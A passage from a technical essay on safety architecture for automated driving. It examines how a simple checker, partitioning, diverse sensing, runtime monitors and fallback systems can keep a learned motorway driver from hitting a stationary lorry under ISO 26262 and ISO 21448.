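For each path that remains, they choose a countermeasure. They can cut the path, make the two elements differ so that the same event does not defeat both, or detect the event in time to stop the car. They can also keep the shared item and develop it to ASIL D, as they must with the brakes. Finally they verify the countermeasure, preferably by causing the failure on purpose and watching whether the checker still rejects a bad trajectory. For the hypothetical car, the result might look like this:

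| Shared item | How one cause defeats both | Countermeasure | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip resets both computers | Separate supplies; the fallback acts if the checker falls silent | Interrupt each supply in turn |
| Clock | A fast clock makes both underestimate the closing speed | Separate clocks that monitor each other | Speed up one clock and wait for the alarm |
| Memory | The planner overwrites the checker's obstacle list | Memory protection in hardware | Make the planner write outside its area |
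| Operating system | The planner uses up the processor time and the checker's verdict comes late | Reserved cores or fixed time slots | Overload the planner and time the verdicts |
| Chip | Overheating or a design error stops both | A second chip of another type | Disable one chip; compare the two designs |
| Communication bus | The planner floods the bus and delays the veto | A separate line for the veto | Flood the bus and time the veto |
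| Map | An old map shows both a lane that roadworks have closed | The checker compares the map with its own sensing | Load a map with known errors |
| Calibration | One wrong camera angle moves the lorry into the next lane for both | Separate calibration and a cross-check | Misalign one sensor |
| Requirements | Both teams build in the same mistake | The checker's team derives its rules from the safety goal | Outside reviewers compare the two derivations |
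| Development team | The same people overlook the same case twice | Separate teams and methods | Check the records of who wrote and reviewed what |
| Training data | Both data sets lack the same rare vehicle | Separate data, or no learned parts in the checker | Test both on vehicles from a third source |

Engineers can test the upper rows of the table by experiment, for example by flooding a bus and measuring the delay. Verifying the last three rows depends much more on judgement.

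### What partitioning removes

Partitioning gives each program a part of the computer that the others cannot use. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots that run critical and non-critical software together, describes the strictest version. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, assigns processor cores, memory and devices to each partition at the start and never reassigns them, so no scheduler can take time away from a critical program. In the paper's estimates for a control loop meant to run a thousand times a second, isolation made the intervals between cycles much more regular and extreme delays smaller.

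For the motorway car, partitioning addresses the memory row and most of the operating system row. If each partition also has its own network connection, it helps with the bus. The planner could disturb the checker through any of these, so partitioning mainly provides freedom from interference. It does not address the clock or the power supply, which need separate hardware.

Partitioning also does not protect the checker from a message that arrives intact but is wrong. *Jiao* notes that the software inside the partitions remains responsible for the meaning of the data they exchange. For instance, if the checker relies on the planner's estimate of road grip and that estimate is dangerously high, the hypervisor will still deliver it on time and uncorrupted. The simplest remedy is for the checker to take only the proposed trajectory from the planner.

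Even well-separated designs exchange some information. The main and fallback channels in Schmid's thesis each have their own sensors, driving strategy, brakes and steering, with independent power and communication, but they still send each other signals for diagnosis and a smooth switchover. In a 2021 presentation, TTTech listed questions for The Autonomous's working group, including what information may cross between fault-containment regions, the parts of a system meant to keep a fault from spreading.

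### What only diversity addresses

Partitioning does not help if both elements would make the same mistake even on separate computers. Engineers then need diversity, which means deliberately building the elements differently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the LHC particle collider, recommends using different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths or power sources for redundant protection. It warns that when each barrier rarely fails on its own, even a small shared cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

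The planner is a neural network with perhaps millions of learned weights, and the checker is a short program that people can read. This diversity makes them unlikely to contain the same coding error, but they may share errors introduced earlier in development, before anyone trained a network or wrote code.

A planner and a checker developed separately can still fail together if they share a faulty requirement. For example, a company's requirements might define the distance to a vehicle ahead as the distance to its rear wheels. For most cars the resulting error is small, but a lorry carrying steel beams may have a load that projects three metres behind its wheels. The planner's team has people label thousands of images according to the definition and trains a network on the labels. The checker's team works separately from the same definition, writing a program and proving that it always stops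 the car before the measured distance runs out. With every such lorry, both elements stop the car with its bonnet under the beams, even though the proof is correct and the checker's code has nothing in common with the network.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) documents a real case of this kind in a different field. Its authors built software that compares two public catalogues of objects orbiting the Earth. The software computed every figure by two routes based on different technology and finished only if the results agreed. The authors had misread a definition, and because both routes implemented the misreading correctly, the results agreed perfectly. Repeating the comparison could not have revealed the error. This is a single incident, and the authors do not claim that it indicates how often such checks fail, but it shows that this kind of failure can occur without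 careless programming.

Unlike in that comparison, a driving checker does not need to agree with the planner about every figure, so its designers can give it a different rule. In the example, they could start from the safety goal that the car must not hit anything and have the checker require measured empty space wherever the car will go. The beams occupy that space whether or not they count as part of the vehicle. This diversity in requirements would help even if one team had built both elements.

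Separate teams give weaker protection. The Eclipse S-CORE checklist includes a shared social and cultural context as an initiator of dependent failures, even between different people, but only for projects that need diverse development. Two teams of engineers who learned to drive in the same country might both forget a road sign that exists only in another country. Using separate teams also does not correct a mistake in a document that both must follow.

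Shared training data matter most if the checker has learned components, for example to recognise vehicles. A kind of trailer that is absent from the shared recordings will be unfamiliar to both the driver and the checker. A checker without learned components can still be affected if its developers use the same recordings to set its thresholds and conclude that a rare situation does not occur. TTTech's presentation also raised the question of what would count as an acceptable diversity strategy for machine learning. Different network designs trained on the same examples would satisfy a requirement for different software, but they would not fill the gap in the examples.

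### Shared shortcomings that are not faults

In the 2011 definitions that exida sets out, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make an element fail. A camera blinded by low sun is not in an abnormal condition, because every camera of that type would react the same way. If the planner and the checker both miss a lorry for this reason, an engineer who applies the definitions literally will find no initiator to list.

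Sari and Reuss addressed this gap in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They applied decomposition to the whole processing chain, from cameras, radar and lidar through the perception algorithms to the decision algorithms on high-performance chips. They also offered several ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the kind of technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. With such an extension, engineers look for road conditions that both technologies handle badly, as well as for broken parts that could defeat both elements.

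For the motorway car, this adds a row to the table. Two cameras from different makers, with separate power supplies and computers, would pass every test for shared faults, but the sun could still dazzle both at once. Giving the checker a lidar instead would reduce that risk, although dense fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Verification also changes, because the developer cannot inject the sun as a fault. The developer has to search for the conditions that trouble both elements, and can never be certain of having found them all.

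The two researchers propose this extension, which goes beyond what the scope of Part 9 requires. A company could complete a conventional dependent failure analysis, leave out the row on low sun and still argue that it meets the standard's definition of independence. Premise 3 in its conventional form is therefore weaker than the argument needs. The question of what the checker must be able to perceive is large enough to need separate treatment.

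### One chip or two

Favaro and Piovesan put their speed check on a separate chip, and many researchers have placed learned and safety-critical software on different computers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), however, hypervisors are becoming the usual way to run software of different criticality on a single platform. Carmakers have a reason to use hypervisors too, because one powerful central computer can replace many small ones.

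A QM element and an ASIL D element may share a chip if the evidence supports it. Analog Devices' *Freedom from interference control of mixed ASIL criticalities* explains that ISO 26262 then requires a detailed dependent failure analysis, in which engineers examine every sub-part of the design to see whether a failure in the QM channel could spread to the ASIL channel. The company acknowledges that this analysis takes considerable resources.

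The faults a checker can cover depend on how much hardware it shares with the component it supervises. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) models this for software built to IEC 61508, the general safety standard on which ISO 26262 is based. A checker on the same processor core as the component covers only systematic faults, such as an error in the component's algorithm. A random hardware fault in the core can disable both, so covering it requires a second core. In the model, cores on the same circuit card share power and a clock, so the checker must be on another card to cover a failure of either. To cover errors in the design of the core or its programming tools, the checker must run on a different type of core.

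Many safety chips have two identical cores that execute the same instructions in lockstep while a comparator looks for differences. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls this the dominant ASIL D mechanism for processors. Lockstep is very good at catching miscalculations caused by random faults in a core, but it does not make the checker independent of the planner, because both cores would run the checker's program and repeat any error in it. Safety islands, which the same paper describes, come closer to what a driving checker needs. They are small dedicated cores that supervise the main computing cluster from elsewhere on the platform.

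Separate cores can still interfere with each other. A literature review, *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), reports that assigning software components to individual cores ensures freedom from interference. Such a claim depends on a condition that Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki make more explicit in their model, which assumes that cores affect each other only through the bus and never through shared memory, caches or input and output. A large neural network moves a lot of data through memory, so this assumption needs proof on a real automotive chip. Hardware can help provide that proof. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) evaluated protection circuits that control access at the memory or device itself, and found that one family of them adds only a small and predictable delay.

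To put the motorway car's planner and checker on one chip, a developer would therefore need to analyse every sub-part they share. Measurements should show that the checker still answers in time while the network runs at full load. The hypervisor must meet ASIL D because its failure would remove the separation between the two elements. Its small size makes this more practical than certifying a full operating system. Something outside the chip must also detect if the whole chip stops or its clock drifts, as the separate monitoring chip does in E-Gas. Using two chips would avoid much of this work, but the shared requirement about rear wheels would remain.

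### Recent work on arguing independence

In 2024, The Autonomous's working group still had not settled how to argue that subsystems are sufficiently independent, and Fraunhofer listed the question among the group's follow-on topics. Later publications have made progress on particular kinds of dependence.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) shows that a safety layer can take some information from the learned layer it protects against and still keep its formal guarantees, despite the apparent breach of independence. The borrowed function must be separate from the one under supervision, and it must be one the car could not drive safely without. In the paper's example, the safety layer supervises obstacle detection and borrows lane detection. An error in finding the lane would endanger the car whether or not the safety layer used the result, so borrowing it adds no new way to fail.

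The reasoning is sound for cascades, but it makes ISO 26262 harder to satisfy. If a lane detection error is dangerous by itself, lane detection inherits the full ASIL, which for the motorway car could mean ASIL D for a neural network. The two functions also use the same sensor inputs, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both, even though separate software branches prevent an error in one from reaching the other.

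*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) addresses the test driving needed before release. It divides the permitted rate of hazardous behaviour between redundant channels, so that developers can validate each against its own target and perhaps drive fewer kilometres. They may do this only after verifying that the channels are independent or including the dependence in the statistical model. The paper identifies unaddressed shared failure modes as a main threat to the result and recommends documenting the independence analysis thoroughly.

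*SafeDSE* automates part of the argument. Its software assigns each component to a processor, a separately written verifier checks the result, and a generator turns the checks into a safety argument. In the arguments produced for benchmark designs, 49 to 62% of the lowest-level claims cited a check by the verifier. The rest were claims that no assignment of software to processors can settle. The fault model excludes design faults that recur in every implementation. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki say that these faults need diverse software development, which their tool does not establish. The rear-wheel definition is a fault of this type, so a design could pass every placement check and the developer would still have to show by other means that the planner and the checker do not share it.

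## What the checker must see: perception as the weak point of verification

The stopping argument for the motorway car holds only if the checker detects the lorry. Premise 2 therefore depends mainly on one input, the checker's perception of the road.

Accident reports suggest how much a checker depends on perception. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control for which investigators have published reports. In three, the system did not detect an object in its path (a lorry, a white semi-trailer and a crash cushion). In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after its classification of the person changed. A checker relying on the same perception would have had no basis for intervening, although these lapses did not necessarily cause each crash.

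### Sharing perception or duplicating it

The simplest checker takes its obstacle list from the learned driver. Chow and colleagues point out that the two controllers in the standard Simplex architecture likewise share the software that turns raw sensor data into objects. If that software misses a lorry, the planner proposes full speed and the checker approves it. One failure is enough to cause a crash, so the perception software inherits ASIL D, the highest level. It usually contains large neural networks, so the developer must still show that a neural network meets ASIL D.

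The alternative is to give the checker its own perception, which must then meet ASIL D itself. Chow and colleagues doubt this can work. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions), and they argue that a conventional one cannot be all three.

Their example is a lidar in falling snow. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the laser readings come from nearby objects, but a motorcycle could fill less than 10% of the view. Lowering the threshold makes the car brake for snowflakes. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem but would probably be too complex to verify. This argument rests on experience and does not prove impossibility, so it does not rule out designs that need less perception or obtain it differently.

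### A separate lidar with conventional processing

A checker needs to know much less about an obstacle than a driver does. According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), it can avoid a collision if it knows the distance to the obstacle, within a known error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It doesn't have to classify the obstacle as a lorry or a wall, which removes the main reason for using a neural network.

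Bansal and colleagues build their checker on an existing algorithm, Depth Clustering. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, and for each direction the algorithm works upwards through their readings, calculating the slope between each point and the one below it. The slope is near zero on a flat road and rises towards 90 degrees at the back of a lorry. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. Since this is plain geometry, the researchers could derive the minimum height at which an obstacle is guaranteed to be detected at each distance. For the lidar in a public data set from the robotaxi company Waymo, that height was under half a metre throughout the sensor's 75-metre range.

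They then calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here *a* is the deceleration, *L* is the longest delay, and *D* is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. This is the motorway car's stopping condition, solved for speed.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found that the algorithm had missed none of them. The labels were inaccurate in 153 cases, and the algorithm had split one vehicle into two in the other 10. The count overstates the evidence somewhat because the same vehicle can appear in many successive frames, as it did in all 10 split detections.

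This is a strong case for premise 2 when the obstacle is a stationary lorry in clear air, because the code suits the verification methods of ISO 26262 and the lorry is far taller than the minimum height. However, detection is certain only to 75 metres, which permits about 82 km/h with the motorway car's deceleration and delay. Driving at 130 km/h would require 179 metres.

The main objection to the guarantee is that it assumes clear air and surfaces that reflect the laser. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the laser's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a range of 7.5 metres, the motorway car could safely drive at only about 22 km/h. The checker would also need a trustworthy way to detect haze, which they leave to other work. Their model also omits the software that suppresses false detections, so it does not prove that the checker is tolerant.

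### Several diverse channels, each at a lower ASIL

Radar works better in fog, and cameras detect some things that lidar misses. A developer might therefore hope to combine several imperfect channels and let each carry a lower ASIL. In a simplified version of BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues use three channels based on radar, camera and lidar, each with a neural network trained on its own data. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking if one comes too close. The car brakes if at least two channels request it, so a single channel can neither prevent necessary braking nor cause needless braking. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving and is not safety-critical, which makes the three channels and their voter a kind of checker.

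The statistical benefit is large. In one worked example, the three channels miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues add one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters, so that a perfect record does not imply a perfect sensor. This gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the voter fails with probability

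p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 faultless encounters to support the same figure.

ISO 26262 nevertheless gives no ASIL reduction for this, as Werling and colleagues explain. No single channel detects every obstacle, so none meets clause 5.4.4's condition of satisfying the requirement alone, and all three keep the original ASIL. That was ASIL B in their example, but the motorway car would need three neural networks at ASIL D. They suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. ISO 21448 already lets developers reduce the validation targets for insufficiencies that cause harm only in combination, subject to independence considerations, in a passage that *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reproduces.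 Diverse sensors can therefore reduce the amount of testing without lowering any ASIL.

The requirement in clause 5.4.4 matters even when the combined failure rate is so low, because sensors of different types often contribute different information instead of duplicating each other. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) calls this "incomplete multisensor redundancy". A vote among three channels is of little use in a situation that only one of them handles well.

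A stationary lorry may be such a situation. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. If this makes both channels fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, the voter fails in those encounters whatever the camera does, and its failure probability rises from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 9,000. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case, so the developer could easily keep believing the lower figure.

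Using separate networks also does not guarantee independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined whether networks err independently on simple image-classification tasks and concluded that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem. Faults can also arise before the networks receive any data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault can shift every position a sensor reports while the sensor still appears to work normally.

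### Decomposition inside a transformer

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (January 2026) proposes putting the redundancy inside one model. The model is a transformer, a neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of its input against each other. Each type of sensor data has its own encoder, which converts the data into points in a common "latent space". Attention combines these points into one representation, and decoders turn it into outputs such as object boxes or driving commands.

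The paper compares the encoders to the redundant elements of an ASIL decomposition. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies information, which the paper calls "directly analogous" to redundant subsystems that keep operating after a fault. It also compares the fusion of the encoders' outputs to a hardware voter.

The decomposition fails because the encoders share a fusion stage and a decoder. An encoder cannot satisfy the safety goal alone, because its output is unusable until both have processed it. If either one misses the lorry, the car crashes even though every encoder worked, so both are single points of failure and inherit ASIL D. A conventional design can tolerate a shared voter because a two-out-of-three rule is short enough to verify. Here the voter is a learned network, and no fixed rule stops one corrupted input from outweighing the others.

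The suggested implementation has even less separation. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps to make a depth map, and passes the merged result to a single Vision Transformer. A wrong calibration angle could misplace the lorry before the data reaches any encoder. The paper also lists monocular depth maps as an input, but software estimates these from a camera image, so they would fail along with the camera.

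The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and it leaves verifying the independence of the representations to future work. The design might well make a learned driver more robust when a sensor degrades. But it doesn't work as an ASIL decomposition for detecting the lorry, because the whole fused network would still have to meet ASIL D.

### Certified control

Chow and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by letting the checker use the learned driver's perception without trusting it. In their architecture, certified control, the main controller must give the checker a proof that each action is safe. Checking the proof can be easy even though finding it may take complex software.

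The proof takes the form of a certificate, which contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically so that the controller cannot alter or invent them. For driving straight ahead, the readings are lidar points. Each one is physical evidence that the line from the sensor to that point was clear. The monitor makes three checks:

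- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points reach across the lane from side to side and from bottom to top.
- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set size.

In snow, the controller leaves out the points it attributes to snowflakes. If enough points remain between the flakes, the certificate passes. The monitor needs no snow filter, and it doesn't matter how the controller chose the points.

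Suppose the planner of the motorway car has missed the lorry and proposes full speed. The lorry blocks the laser beams, so all the readings from that part of the lane are closer than the stopping distance. If the controller includes these readings, the distance check fails. If it omits them, the lorry-sized gap fails the density check. It cannot substitute false points because they would lack a valid signature. The checker therefore rejects the proposal, although it has no perception software of its own.

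The density check relies on a simple lemma. If neighbouring points on a line are never more than δ apart, and the outermost points lie within δ of the lane's edges, then any object wider than δ must overlap at least one point. Chow and colleagues used the automated prover Z3 to check the lemma for rows of up to about 100 points, and proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification. The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the lidar controller had 2,162, including libraries.

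They tested the system on a car at one-tenth scale. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the monitor accepted certificates for a clear path. They then made the controller mistake plastic cables, standing in for fallen branches, for snow. The monitor rejected those certificates because of the gaps. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but they are far from a test at motorway speed. They implemented the signatures only in a timing experiment, where signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with the fastest method.

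A certificate can establish only that nothing above a certain size is in the way. In an earlier version of the work by Chow and colleagues, one setting ruled out objects at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, which is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. At the same angular spacing, the limit at 179 metres would be about 1.7 metres, and the horizontal check would still detect a lorry. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, or tell from a clear lane whether anyone is about to pull into it.

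The certificate could also have its largest gaps where the motorway is clearest, because the specification accepts only reflections as evidence and a beam that meets nothing returns nothing. A developer could let the lidar sign "no return" readings too, but a missing return can also mean that a dark surface absorbed the beam. The monitor would then rely on the assumption that the lorry's paint reflects enough light to be detected. The main objection to using the lidar certificate for the motorway car is that, although it removes the perception software from the trusted base, it leaves the sensor there, with all its physical limits.

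Camera-based certificates are weaker still. To check where the lane is, the monitor tests whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and consistent with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several lane errors but failed when other cars hid the markings or a line had faded. Chow and colleagues consider this certificate inherently less trustworthy than one based on physical lidar readings, because lane lines are a social convention.

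The approach also assumes that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design. An end-to-end network may not contain an explicit reason for concluding that the road is clear, so its developers would have to build a separate component to find the evidence. That component would not need a high ASIL, because the checker would reject a bad certificate.

### A learned channel with its own monitor

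Developers can also accept that the checker needs a neural network and put a monitor on that network. In 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep* recommended "safety cage" architectures of this kind. The monitor checks whether the network's output is plausible, which may be much easier than perceiving the road.

The most encouraging results come from *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which tested a monitor that follows objects over time. In difficult scenarios, the perception network failed 31 times without any internal sign of failure, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, a pedestrian close to the car vanished from the network's output without having left the area. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper attributes a missed failure to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor. That distinction does little to support premise 2, because the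 lack of a complete specification is one reason the network could not reach ASIL D.

Correcting the network's output has a similar problem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) used 54 simulated scenarios, all of which ended safely when the car had perfect perception. With a learned perception module, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction method estimates from data how far the module's output can be from the truth, and it made 33 of those 45 safe. In the other 12, the error exceeded the estimated bounds, so the theorem that guarantees safety did not apply.

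*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) measures residual hazard, the proportion of dangerous inputs that a monitor accepts. It was about 6% for the object-tracking monitor, and the comparable figure for the correction method was 27%. The researchers chose hard scenarios, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving, but they are still much too high for the monitor to carry an ASIL D requirement alone.

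Other monitors examine the network's internal activity, but *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that this can look normal even when the prediction is unreliable. *TRIM* (2026) tracks such activity over time to predict missed objects in lidar data. It outperformed a comparable single-frame monitor, but the paper presents it as a supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

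A monitor that tracks objects over time can raise the alarm if the stationary lorry appears in the network's output and then vanishes. If the network never detects the lorry, the monitor has no change to flag, and an empty motorway is a plausible output. The developer could add a rule that every large object a separate lidar detects must also appear in the network's output. That would catch the lorry, but the guarantee would come from the lidar and would hold only within its range in that day's weather.

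## When rejecting a command is not enough: fallback and false alarms

Suppose the checker has detected the lorry and rejects the planner's trajectory. The car is still travelling at 130 km/h, and now nothing is steering or braking it. An engine monitor can cut the power and rely on the human driver to control the car. In the motorway car the driver is reading, so another component must bring the car to a stop. Premise 4 holds only if that component acts in time and the stop is safe.

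### Fail-silent, fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers have several terms for how a system behaves after a fault and use them loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) proposes stricter definitions. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and enters a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system continues safely with reduced performance, as an engine does in limp-home mode. A fail-operational system continues with at least its nominal performance. Many engineers also call a system fail-operational if it keeps just enough function to reach a safe state. A motorway car without an attentive driver must be fail-operational at least in this looser sense.

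A fail-silent component produces no output once it has failed. The commander and monitor that Mehmed and colleagues describe form a fail-silent pair, because the monitor withholds any trajectory it cannot approve. Whether silence is safe depends on the rest of the vehicle. In Stolte and colleagues' example of a two-motor steering system, if one motor fails and goes limp, the steering is fail-operational as long as the other can supply all the required torque. A silent doer/checker pair likewise needs a second channel that can drive the vehicle.

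The second channel's goal is usually a "minimal risk condition", the state an automated vehicle adopts when it cannot finish its trip. Stolte and colleagues warn that this is only whatever state the safety mechanisms can reach, and its risk may still be unacceptable. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, give the example of a car stopped in the fast lane. They conclude that simple fallbacks, such as automatic emergency braking, are difficult to use on motorways.

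### Time limits for the response

Developers work out a fault tolerant time interval, as ISO 26262 does not prescribe a fixed number of seconds. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines this interval as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. It applies when no safety mechanism intervenes. An example in the blog post *FTTI* (2024) uses 500 milliseconds for unintended acceleration.

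Within this interval, the safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react. They can bring the vehicle to a safe state or start emergency operation, a temporary mode that lasts until the vehicle reaches a safe state. Developers must specify how long emergency operation can last before its risk becomes unreasonable. An automated car needs this mode because, as Schorn (2021) explains, certain systems must keep working after a failure until a human takes over or the vehicle has manoeuvred itself to safety.

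The interval is difficult to apply to a learned driver because it starts with a fault. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of supervised test drives in which faults caused 14% of disengagements (early ends to automated control), while functional insufficiencies caused 69%. If the planner misclassifies a pale trailer as sky, no fault has occurred, so the interval has no starting point. The developer has to derive the deadline from the distance to the trailer instead.

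### One rejection, from detection to standstill

The motorway car needs 179 metres to stop, including half a second before braking starts. If the checker rejects the planner's trajectory at exactly that distance from the stationary lorry, the response unfolds as follows:

| Time after rejection | Distance to lorry | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 179 m | 130 km/h | The checker rejects the trajectory |
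| 0.5 s | 161 m | 130 km/h | The fallback starts to brake |
| 5.0 s | 40 m | 65 km/h | Without braking, the car would hit the lorry now |
| 9.4 s | 0 m | 0 km/h | The car stops just short of the lorry |

Without intervention, the car will hit the lorry in five seconds, but it needs more than nine seconds to stop. It therefore cannot reach a safe state in that time and can only begin emergency operation. Allowing five seconds to start braking would also be dangerous, because if the fallback took even two seconds to take over, the car would hit the lorry at about 75 km/h. Handing control to the person who is reading is not an option.

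The fallback must also steer during the nine seconds, because a car that brakes on a bend with its wheels straight leaves its lane. The car ends up stopped in a live lane, which is better than hitting the lorry, but if there is no lorry the fallback should look for a better place to stop. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which this search could take several minutes. Emergency operation would have to last that long, and a fallback that can only brake in its lane would not be enough.

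### Why the fallback needs a high ASIL

After a rejection, only the fallback can prevent the collision, so it needs ASIL D in the cut-set analysis when the planner is rated QM. The sensors, power supply, steering and brakes it relies on need the same level. Fu and colleagues assign integrity levels in a similar way. Their monitors of the driving functions need only low integrity, and the monitors of the main computers need medium integrity. The separate safety controller, which can drive the car using its own sensors and network, needs high integrity.

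A fallback rarely has to act, so it has to run all the time or it could fail without anyone noticing. In the BMW design examined in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), the fallback channel has its own sensors and control unit and remains in a "ready" state while the nominal channel drives. If the fallback fails, the car has lost its protection, even though the planner may still be driving well. Fu and colleagues then have the car drive to the nearest repair shop, which is comfortable for the passengers but leaves only an emergency stop without sensors if the nominal channel fails too.

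The model used to check the switching logic had more than a billion states. An earlier version of the logic had passed when its network could hold one or two waiting messages, but it could lock up when there was room for three. This happened when reports of a failed safety sensor filled the network just as a controller tried to send the command for the detour. Road tests would be unlikely to reveal such an error, which is a good argument for formally verifying the switchover.

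The proof assumes, however, that the system detects every fault and switches modes instantly. It also treats the vehicle as safe from the moment a safe stop or an emergency stop begins. For the motorway car, this leaves out nearly nine seconds of braking and the traffic behind. The proof therefore supports the claim that a working component takes control, but not that the stop is safe, which premise 4 has to establish.

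### Kopetz's four-part architecture

Something must carry out the switch from doer to fallback after a rejection, and it must not become a new single point of failure. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz therefore proposed an architecture with four parts, which Wilfried Steiner of TTTech describes in TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*:

- The primary system drives in normal operation.
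- The fallback system continuously produces its own commands for bringing the car to a stop.
- The monitoring system checks the output of both.
- The decision system forwards the primary system's output if the monitor approves it, and the fallback's output otherwise.

The first three parts are complex, so the design allows them to fail in any way. For example, a faulty primary system might send a harmless trajectory to the monitor and a fatal one to the decision system. To counter this, the decision system sends the trajectory it received back to the monitor, which compares the two versions (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026, *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*). The decision system is simple enough to verify and exists in two copies.

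Kopetz's monitor also checks the fallback, which limits the damage if the fallback plans a dangerous stop. But if the monitor stops responding, nothing can approve either trajectory, and the car carries out a stop stored in advance. According to TrustMotion, an exhaustive search of the possible failure scenarios showed that the architecture is safe. This result concerns the logic of the four parts under their assumed failure behaviour and does not guarantee that the monitor recognises every dangerous trajectory on a real road.

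### The Autonomous working group's comparison

According to Fraunhofer, the working group of The Autonomous sorted the architectures it found into monolithic, symmetric and asymmetric designs. A monolithic design has a single computing channel, a symmetric one has several equivalent channels, and an asymmetric one has channels that do different jobs. The group judged them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety of the intended functionality (the subject of ISO 21448). It preferred doer/checker/fallback designs, which make ASIL decomposition easier and include a fallback that keeps the system available after a failure.

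The main alternative to a checker is voting, in which several complete channels run in parallel and the vehicle follows the majority. In a panel discussion reported in TrustMotion's *We need to have redundancy*, Philip Koopman argued for a checker on the grounds that many driving decisions have no single right answer, so comparing two channels does not work well. One planner might overtake a van while another stays behind it, and both could be right. A checker needs to judge only whether the proposed plan is acceptable.

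Drago and colleagues, two of whom work for TTTech Auto, later modelled the group's four reference architectures for a Level 4 motorway function. They assumed that each complex subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours and each simple one once in a million. They also assumed that a stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. With these baseline values, the model gave the following results:

| Architecture | How it works | Result |
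|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | Two voters look for agreement among three full channels | Keeps driving longest if healthy channels seldom disagree; least safe if they often do |
| Kopetz's architecture | One monitor checks both primary and fallback; any single failure leads to a stop | Second-highest safety over 35,000 hours, but shorter operation |
| Layered doer/checker/fallback | Primary and fallback each have their own checker; driving can continue after some failures | Highest safety over 35,000 hours, but more unsafe endings in the very long run |
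| AD-EYE | A second channel supervises the first and provides the fallback | Highest probability of eventually ending in a safe stop |

The voting result shows how unnecessary interventions can make a car less safe. In the worst case, healthy channels disagreed once in 10,000 hours. The voters then found no majority and triggered a stored stop, which failed 15% of the time. This made the design less safe than any of the others, despite its redundancy.

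The numerical ranking is provisional because the failure rates are estimates, the model includes no repairs, and nobody has validated it against real vehicles. The model also counts every stop that a working fallback completes as safe, and only the stored stop can go wrong. The safety channel in *AD-EYE* (Mohan and Törngren, 2019) aims more modestly to stop the vehicle as safely as possible. If the model assigned some risk to ordinary fallback stops, designs that stop after the first failure would probably look worse.

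### How the learned driver becomes safety-relevant again

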